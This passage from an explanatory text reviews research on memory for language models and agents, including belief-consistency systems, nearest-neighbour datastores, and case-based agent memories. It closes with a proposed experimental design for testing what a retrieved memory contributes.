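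A program then checks the answers against 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Breaking a rule adds a penalty, and so does changing one of the model's answers, with a higher penalty for more confident answers. The program searches for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model accepts "a swallow is a bird" with a confidence of 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" with 0.6, and that the penalty for being both is 1. Keeping both answers gives a total of 1, rejecting "bird" gives 0.9 and rejecting "fish" gives 0.6, so the program rejects "fish".

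The corrected answers also help the model answer new questions. The model answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when its input included the statement that a swallow is not a fish. Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of accepted sentences that are true with the share of true sentences that are accepted. F1 rose from 69.3 for the model alone to 79.5 with these reminders, 85.8 with the rules and 86.6 with both.

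People can read and correct this memory, as they can the bank's. When someone fixed about six wrong beliefs after the first tenth of the questions, the final F1 rose 2 points more than the fixes themselves accounted for. The rules can also introduce errors. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the program reversed this because of weak hints, such as rats catching mice and having tails.

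BeliefBank depends on rules that people selected. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model supply its own. Their system, REFLEX, prompts the model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, then prompts it to judge whether those reasons are true and whether they imply the answer. It repeats this for each reason, producing a network of more than 350 statements for an average question. It then removes contradictions in much the same way as BeliefBank.

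On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised the share of applicable rules that the beliefs satisfied from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set. BeliefBank's rules brought in knowledge from outside the model, which may be why they improved accuracy and REFLEX's didn't. In one example, REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung, because the model never produced the rule that one lung is enough. REFLEX builds a new network for every question, and Kassner and colleagues left a lasting store of beliefs, shared between questions, to future work.

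## Testing whether recalled cases support reasoning

The bank's memory can label "I was charged twice for one coffee" by matching it to stored complaints about double charges. Other questions require combining facts that no single stored case contains. Suppose one case shows that the bank sends refunds for closed accounts by cheque, and another shows that it refunds foreign payments at the original exchange rate. A customer who has closed an account and is owed a refund in dollars needs both rules, but a vote between the two cases can only pick one.

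### A question about two rivers

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, illustrate the difference with a question about which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an eleventh-century earl of Northumbria, went to live. Answering it requires knowing both that Copsi went to York and that the Ouse and the Foss meet there.

They gave the question to a language model with a datastore of the kind Khandelwal and colleagues introduced. The search found both facts, one in a passage about Copsi and the other in a passage about York. It also found a passage about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, which continues with the word "founded". The probabilities were:

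| Next word | Model | Neighbours | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouse | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| founded | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Giving the neighbours half the weight in the mixture raised the probability of the right word, "Ouse", only from 0.02 to 0.03, but raised that of a useless word, "founded", from 0.01 to 0.08. Geng and colleagues used weights of only 0.1 or 0.2 in their experiments, but "founded" is still more probable than "Ouse" at any weight above about 0.08.

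The vote fails here because each stored context votes separately for the word that followed it. The passage about Copsi mentions York, but the formula cannot use this to give the passage about York more weight. A passage about Koblenz, where the Moselle joins the Rhine, might match the end of the question just as well. A person would search twice, first for Copsi's town and then for its rivers.

Some newer systems search repeatedly. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) links stored events and facts in a network, which a language model searches in several steps. It scored 3.4 points higher than earlier memory systems on recollecting events and 13.4 points higher on reasoning across them. These results fit the idea that matching alone is a poor way to combine facts, but they compare whole systems and don't isolate the effect of repeated search.

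### Twenty tasks and two datastores

Geng and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and built two datastores for each. One, called Wiki, has 610 million tokens, although nearly three quarters of them come from news articles. The other, called Math, has 200 million tokens from 3,940 mathematics textbooks. They chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity and used those settings for all twenty tasks.

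Each datastore lowered perplexity on text of its own kind. With Llama 2, the Wiki datastore reduced it from 10.63 to 9.74 on Wikipedia articles, and the Math datastore reduced it from 7.90 to 7.23 on textbooks. Using the wrong datastore raised perplexity in both cases.

Nine of the tasks, which covered sentiment, topic, and whether one sentence follows from another, seemed solvable by matching patterns. Adding Wiki raised accuracy in 18 of 27 comparisons, lowered it in 5 and left it the same in 4. Most of the gains were under one percentage point. Two of the larger changes were in Llama 3's accuracy on sentence pairs, which fell from 70.8% to 61.4% on RTE and rose from 64.3% to 71.4% on CB, a gain of four answers. Adding Math made no significant difference overall, but Llama 2's accuracy at recognising one-sided news fell from 64.2% to 50.4%.

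Retrieval can improve a prediction even when the recalled text is irrelevant. Llama 2 alone classified a favourable comment containing the words "humorous, artsy, and even cute" as negative. With the Math datastore, it correctly predicted "positive", apparently because a textbook passage about coding experimental data continued with that word. Geng and colleagues call this coincidental.

The other eleven tasks need some reasoning. These are the scores for six of them:

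| Task | Llama 2 | With Wiki | Llama 3 | With Wiki | Mistral | With Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, facts | 23.18 | 22.53 | 23.64 | 24.00 | 20.63 | 20.58 |
| HotpotQA, combining facts | 22.72 | 22.53 | 25.14 | 24.48 | 20.96 | 20.80 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 41.81 | 38.31 | 44.88 | 43.94 | 46.42 | 46.16 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 14.83 | 12.05 | 45.72 | 44.28 | 36.30 | 36.45 |
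| BBH, mixed puzzles | 30.69 | 32.08 | 39.67 | 39.01 | 43.37 | 42.69 |
| Winogrande, common sense | 69.37 | 70.32 | 73.95 | 73.95 | 74.19 | 74.66 |

Across all eleven tasks and both datastores, the score fell in 56 of 66 comparisons, mostly by less than a point, and rose in nine. Wiki raised the scores of Llama 3 on Natural Questions, Mistral on GSM8K, Llama 2 on BBH, and two of the three models on Winogrande. Math raised them for Mistral on GSM8K, two models on BBH, and one on Winogrande. Geng and colleagues attribute Mistral's gains on GSM8K to randomness, because its settings hardly changed the predictions.

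The neighbours' low weight partly explains why the losses are so small. Geng and colleagues therefore searched for the weight that gave the best predictions of the right answers on a few examples from some of the tasks. The best weight was close to zero for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions), and between 0.09 and 0.22 for three sentiment tasks.

Retrieved passages can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered Don S. Davis. When given retrieved passages that were only about *Stargate*, it named another member of that cast. A BBH puzzle asks how many instruments someone has, given three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The model correctly answered 11, but changed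 this to 10 when the search supplied numbers from unrelated passages.

### When the answer is among the neighbours

To find out whether poor retrieval was to blame, Geng and colleagues built datastores that contained the test questions together with their answers. The right answer was then always among the neighbours. The model's scores match those of Llama 3 in the main experiments:

| Questions | Score, model alone | Score with the answer among the neighbours | Perplexity of the answer |
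|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 46.4 | 112.6 to 8.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 49.9 | 158.3 to 8.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.8 | 95.6 | 255.8 to 9.4 |

Better retrieval nearly doubled the first two scores, but the model still missed many questions whose answers were in the datastore, so retrieval can't be the only problem. On OpenBookQA, the model only had to choose among given answers, and a modest rise in the right answer's probability is often enough for that.

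The perplexities suggest that the remaining errors occurred because the neighbours' votes had too little weight to correct the model. In the main Llama 3 experiments, that weight was 0.1. If it was the same here, a unanimous vote for the right word would give that word a probability of at least 0.1, and so a perplexity of at most 10. The measured values are just below 10, so the neighbours probably gave the right word nearly all their votes. The combined prediction would still be wrong whenever the model gave a wrong word a probability more than about 0.11 higher than the right word's.

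If so, this experiment is better evidence about the mixing formula than about reasoning. A larger weight would have corrected more answers, but only because the datastore contained the questions themselves, which turned even HotpotQA into a matching task. With the ordinary datastore, the best weight for the same questions was close to zero, so no single fixed weight can suit both datastores.

Geng and colleagues' computing budget limited them to datastores of up to 610 million tokens and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They think a larger datastore of general web text is unlikely to improve reasoning, but they don't rule it out. Their findings may also not apply to larger models.

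### From stored corrections to stored attempts

A language model can adapt a stored case that it reads, which a vote can't do. In an early use of this, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment*, stored questions that GPT-3 had misunderstood, each with a user's clarification. For example, when asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 gave one that sounds similar, and the user explained that the word should have a similar meaning. When a later question resembled a stored one, the system added the clarification to the prompt. Their tests used simulated users.

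Later systems store whole attempts at a task. They serve *agents*, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, base theirs on the case-based reasoning that Aamodt and Plaza described. It works in five steps:

1. After each task, a program stores a case with three parts: the task, the plan, and a reward label of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
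2. An encoder called SimCSE turns the description of the task into an embedding. The plan and the label stay as they are.
3. For a new task, the program retrieves the K cases with the highest cosine similarity, including failures.
4. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads these cases and writes a plan.
5. A second model carries out the plan, and the program stores the result as a new case.

A similar case isn't necessarily a useful one, so Zhou and colleagues also tried learning which cases to retrieve. A small network estimates Q(s, c), the probability that reading case c will lead to success on task s. Training minimises

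−r · ln Q(s, c) − (1 − r) · ln(1 − Q(s, c))

where r is the reward label of the attempt. The program then retrieves the K cases with the highest Q instead of the highest cosine.

### What the cases added

Zhou and colleagues varied K on seven sets of questions that require searching the web. They measured F1, here the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and those of the right one:

| Cases retrieved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
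|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.9 |

Retrieving one case provides 80% of the largest gain, and retrieving more than four brings no further improvement. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) likewise found that retrieving five attempts instead of three changed results by less than two points on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Another experiment makes the cases look less important. The agent went through five rounds of learning, with these accuracies in per cent:

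| Round | No cases | Most similar cases | Cases chosen by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.65 | 79.84 | 80.46 |
| 3 | 82.62 | 83.09 | 84.10 |
| 5 | 84.47 | 84.85 | 85.44 |

The agent improved by nearly six points without any cases, so most of the improvement over the rounds can't come from the memory. The advantage of retrieving similar cases shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small later gains to running out of new questions, since they had only about 3,000, but they don't explain why the agent improved so much without cases.

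Cases also helped with unfamiliar kinds of questions. With cases collected from four of the question sets, the agent gained between 4.7 and 9.6 points on the other three. This could mean that good plans carry over between topics, or that any example of a sensible plan helps, however dissimilar the task. Retrieving random cases would distinguish these explanations, but the main experiments don't include that comparison.

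The result on GAIA, a collection of tasks for AI assistants, is harder to interpret. The system scored 87.9% on the validation tasks, but it stored its attempts over three passes through those tasks, and a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Some of that score may come from recalling earlier attempts at the same task. On separate test tasks, the system scored 79.4% using the cases stored during validation.

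Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Experience Retrieval*, later ran two small models with Memento on four mathematics tests. Memento improved all eight results, by 1.5 to 7.7 points. On GSM8K, where Wiki had lowered Llama 2's score, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 94.7% with one model and from 77.3% to 82.9% with the other. Geng and colleagues used different models, but the contrast is plausible because a model that reads an earlier solution can reuse its method with new numbers, while a vote on the next word can only copy the old numbers.

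Retrieval slowed the system from 0.85 to 3.9 seconds per problem. Li and colleagues' own method, which stores experience in the weights of a small network, was faster and scored higher on all eight tests. But nobody can look up the cases behind its output, which is also true of the network that replaced a datastore in *MLP Memory*.

### The right case may not help

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, ran the comparison with unrelated cases that *Memento* lacks. Their agent had to fix 99 bugs in real software, with access to 300 earlier attempts at other problems. For each bug, the benchmark specifies which earlier attempt is related, so the researchers could supply the right one without relying on a search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results were:

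| What the agent received | Bugs fixed, of 99 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, three runs | 23, 26, 25 |
| Summary of an unrelated attempt | 23 |
| Summary of the related attempt | 23 |
| Full record of the related attempt | 24 |
| Structured document about the related attempt | 26 |
| REM, three runs | 27, 29, 26 |

The agent did no better with the related summary than with the unrelated one. The full record, about 100,000 tokens long, raised the agent's costs by 70% without a clear benefit. REM, the researchers' system, searches for a related attempt and supplies a document of about 270 tokens on where the fault was, what caused it, and how the earlier agent fixed it and checked the fix. If the new agent's fix fails a test, REM also shows it the old code changes, but only once.

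Even REM's advantage could be due to chance. Over three runs, REM fixed 20 bugs that the agent without memory missed, but missed 12 that the agent without memory fixed. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 5.7 (√32), so a net gain of 8 isn't convincing. The 17% reduction in cost is better established.

The effect also depended on the model. The structured document raised three weaker models' scores by 1 to 4 points. The two strongest models did worse with every form of memory tested, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 47.5% to 39.4%. Supplying the document for the right attempt didn't prevent the losses, so bad retrieval doesn't explain them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the old solution distracts a model that would have found the fault unaided. Each model had only one run per condition, so the experiment needs repeating.

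*LifeMem* (2026) also found larger gains for weaker models. But *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a weak model that needed less memory, so a model's strength alone doesn't determine how much memory is useful.

Adapting a recalled case to the new task seems to help. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compared giving an agent a full earlier attempt with giving it a version adapted to the new task. The adapted version raised success to 62.3% and used 48.9% fewer tokens. The search found a reusable case for 94.8% of tasks, so many failures occurred even though a suitable case was available. Full attempts helped less as they got longer.

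### Storing attempts or the lessons from them

Many systems store general lessons instead of the attempts behind them. Lessons are shorter and easier to read, but a wrong one can spread. If it leads the agent to act badly, the record of that attempt goes into the memory, and a model that later draws lessons from the record may produce the same wrong lesson. Deleting the original lesson doesn't remove these later copies.

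Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared both approaches in simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, success rates after ten rounds of learning were:

| What the agent keeps | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Attempts and lessons | 49.3% |
| Attempts only | 53.5% |
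| Attempts, with temporary lessons for each task | 59.9% |

Adding stored lessons to the attempts lowered the average by about four points. With Llama 4 on the science tasks, it lowered success from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% without any memory.

In the last row, the agent draws new lessons from retrieved attempts and discards the lessons after the task. It chooses how to use the attempts by looking up ten similar earlier tasks and comparing how well each method worked, weighting the results by similarity and recency in a way similar to the bank's weighted vote. Methods with few results get a bonus so that the agent doesn't settle on one method too early.

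With a Qwen model and this last method, retrieving five attempts worked better than retrieving one or ten. The success rate on household tasks was 86.0% with one attempt, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. On shopping tasks, it was 46.0%, 54.0% and 48.7%.

In a separate test with 30 tasks, Wang and colleagues supplied lessons that were deliberately right or wrong. The success rate was 23% without lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% amounts to about one task, so this test doesn't show that wrong lessons did harm.

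*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also finds that stored attempts are competitive with lessons, and recommends testing any set of lessons against the attempts it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a compromise that links each lesson to its evidence, so that the agent can check whether the lesson applies. A person could use the same links to trace a bad lesson to its source.

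### How to test such a memory

Suppose the bank builds an agent that drafts replies to complaints, using a memory of past complaints and how clerks resolved them. To find out what the memory contributes, the bank could run the agent on the same new complaints under several conditions:

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No cases | What the agent can do without the memory |
| Random cases of similar length | Whether any example helps, for instance by showing the expected format |
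| Nearest cases | Whether similarity adds anything beyond random examples |
| Nearest cases with wrong outcomes | Whether the agent relies on the recorded results |
| Right cases, chosen by a clerk | Whether the search or the use of cases limits success |

The fourth condition would reverse the success and failure labels in the bank. If the replies are just as good, the agent is ignoring the labels. If they get much worse, a few wrong labels in the real memory could also make replies considerably worse.

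The random condition matters most and is easy to leave out. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) includes a similar condition, although it tests which memories to keep rather than which to retrieve. Its selection method scored 65.3, compared with 59.8 for keeping memories by similarity, 54.2 for keeping recent ones and 51.7 for keeping random ones. Comparing the method only with a no-memory baseline would not have shown how much the selection mattered.

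None of these conditions tests whether the agent can combine cases. For that, the bank needs complaints that take two rules to resolve, such as the refund in dollars to a closed account. It should invent the rules for the test, because a model might guess real ones from its training. Each complaint then goes to the agent with neither case, with each case alone, with both, and with whatever the search finds. For 100 such complaints, the results might be:

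| Cases supplied | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Only the closed account | 15 |
| Only the foreign payment | 20 |
| Both | 75 |
| The five nearest, from the search | 35 |

With these invented figures, the agent can usually combine two cases, since it scores 75 with both and far less with either alone. The fall to 35 suggests that the search is the problem. All five nearest cases may be about closed accounts, for example, because the complaint mostly describes one. Retrieving more cases like these would not help, but letting the agent search again after reading the first case might. If the agent had scored only 25 with both cases, a better search couldn't have solved the problem.

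The bank should remove earlier attempts at the test complaints from the memory, because recalling an old answer to the same complaint doesn't require combining anything. It should also run each condition several times, because Chen and colleagues' agent fixed between 23 and 26 bugs across runs with the same set-up. The test should cover many different complaints, not just rewordings of a few. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 samples for each of six kinds of task, but each set of 15 comes from five wordings of one case, each tested three times.

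These comparisons are needed even when similarity scores are high. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) reports 108 retrievals by an agent that writes programs to analyse data. The retrieved cases had an average embedding similarity of 0.88 to the new problem, but the resulting code had an average similarity of only 0.31 to the stored code. The agent may have borrowed ideas without copying code, or it may have ignored the cases. Stocker leaves the experiments that could distinguish these two explanations to future work.
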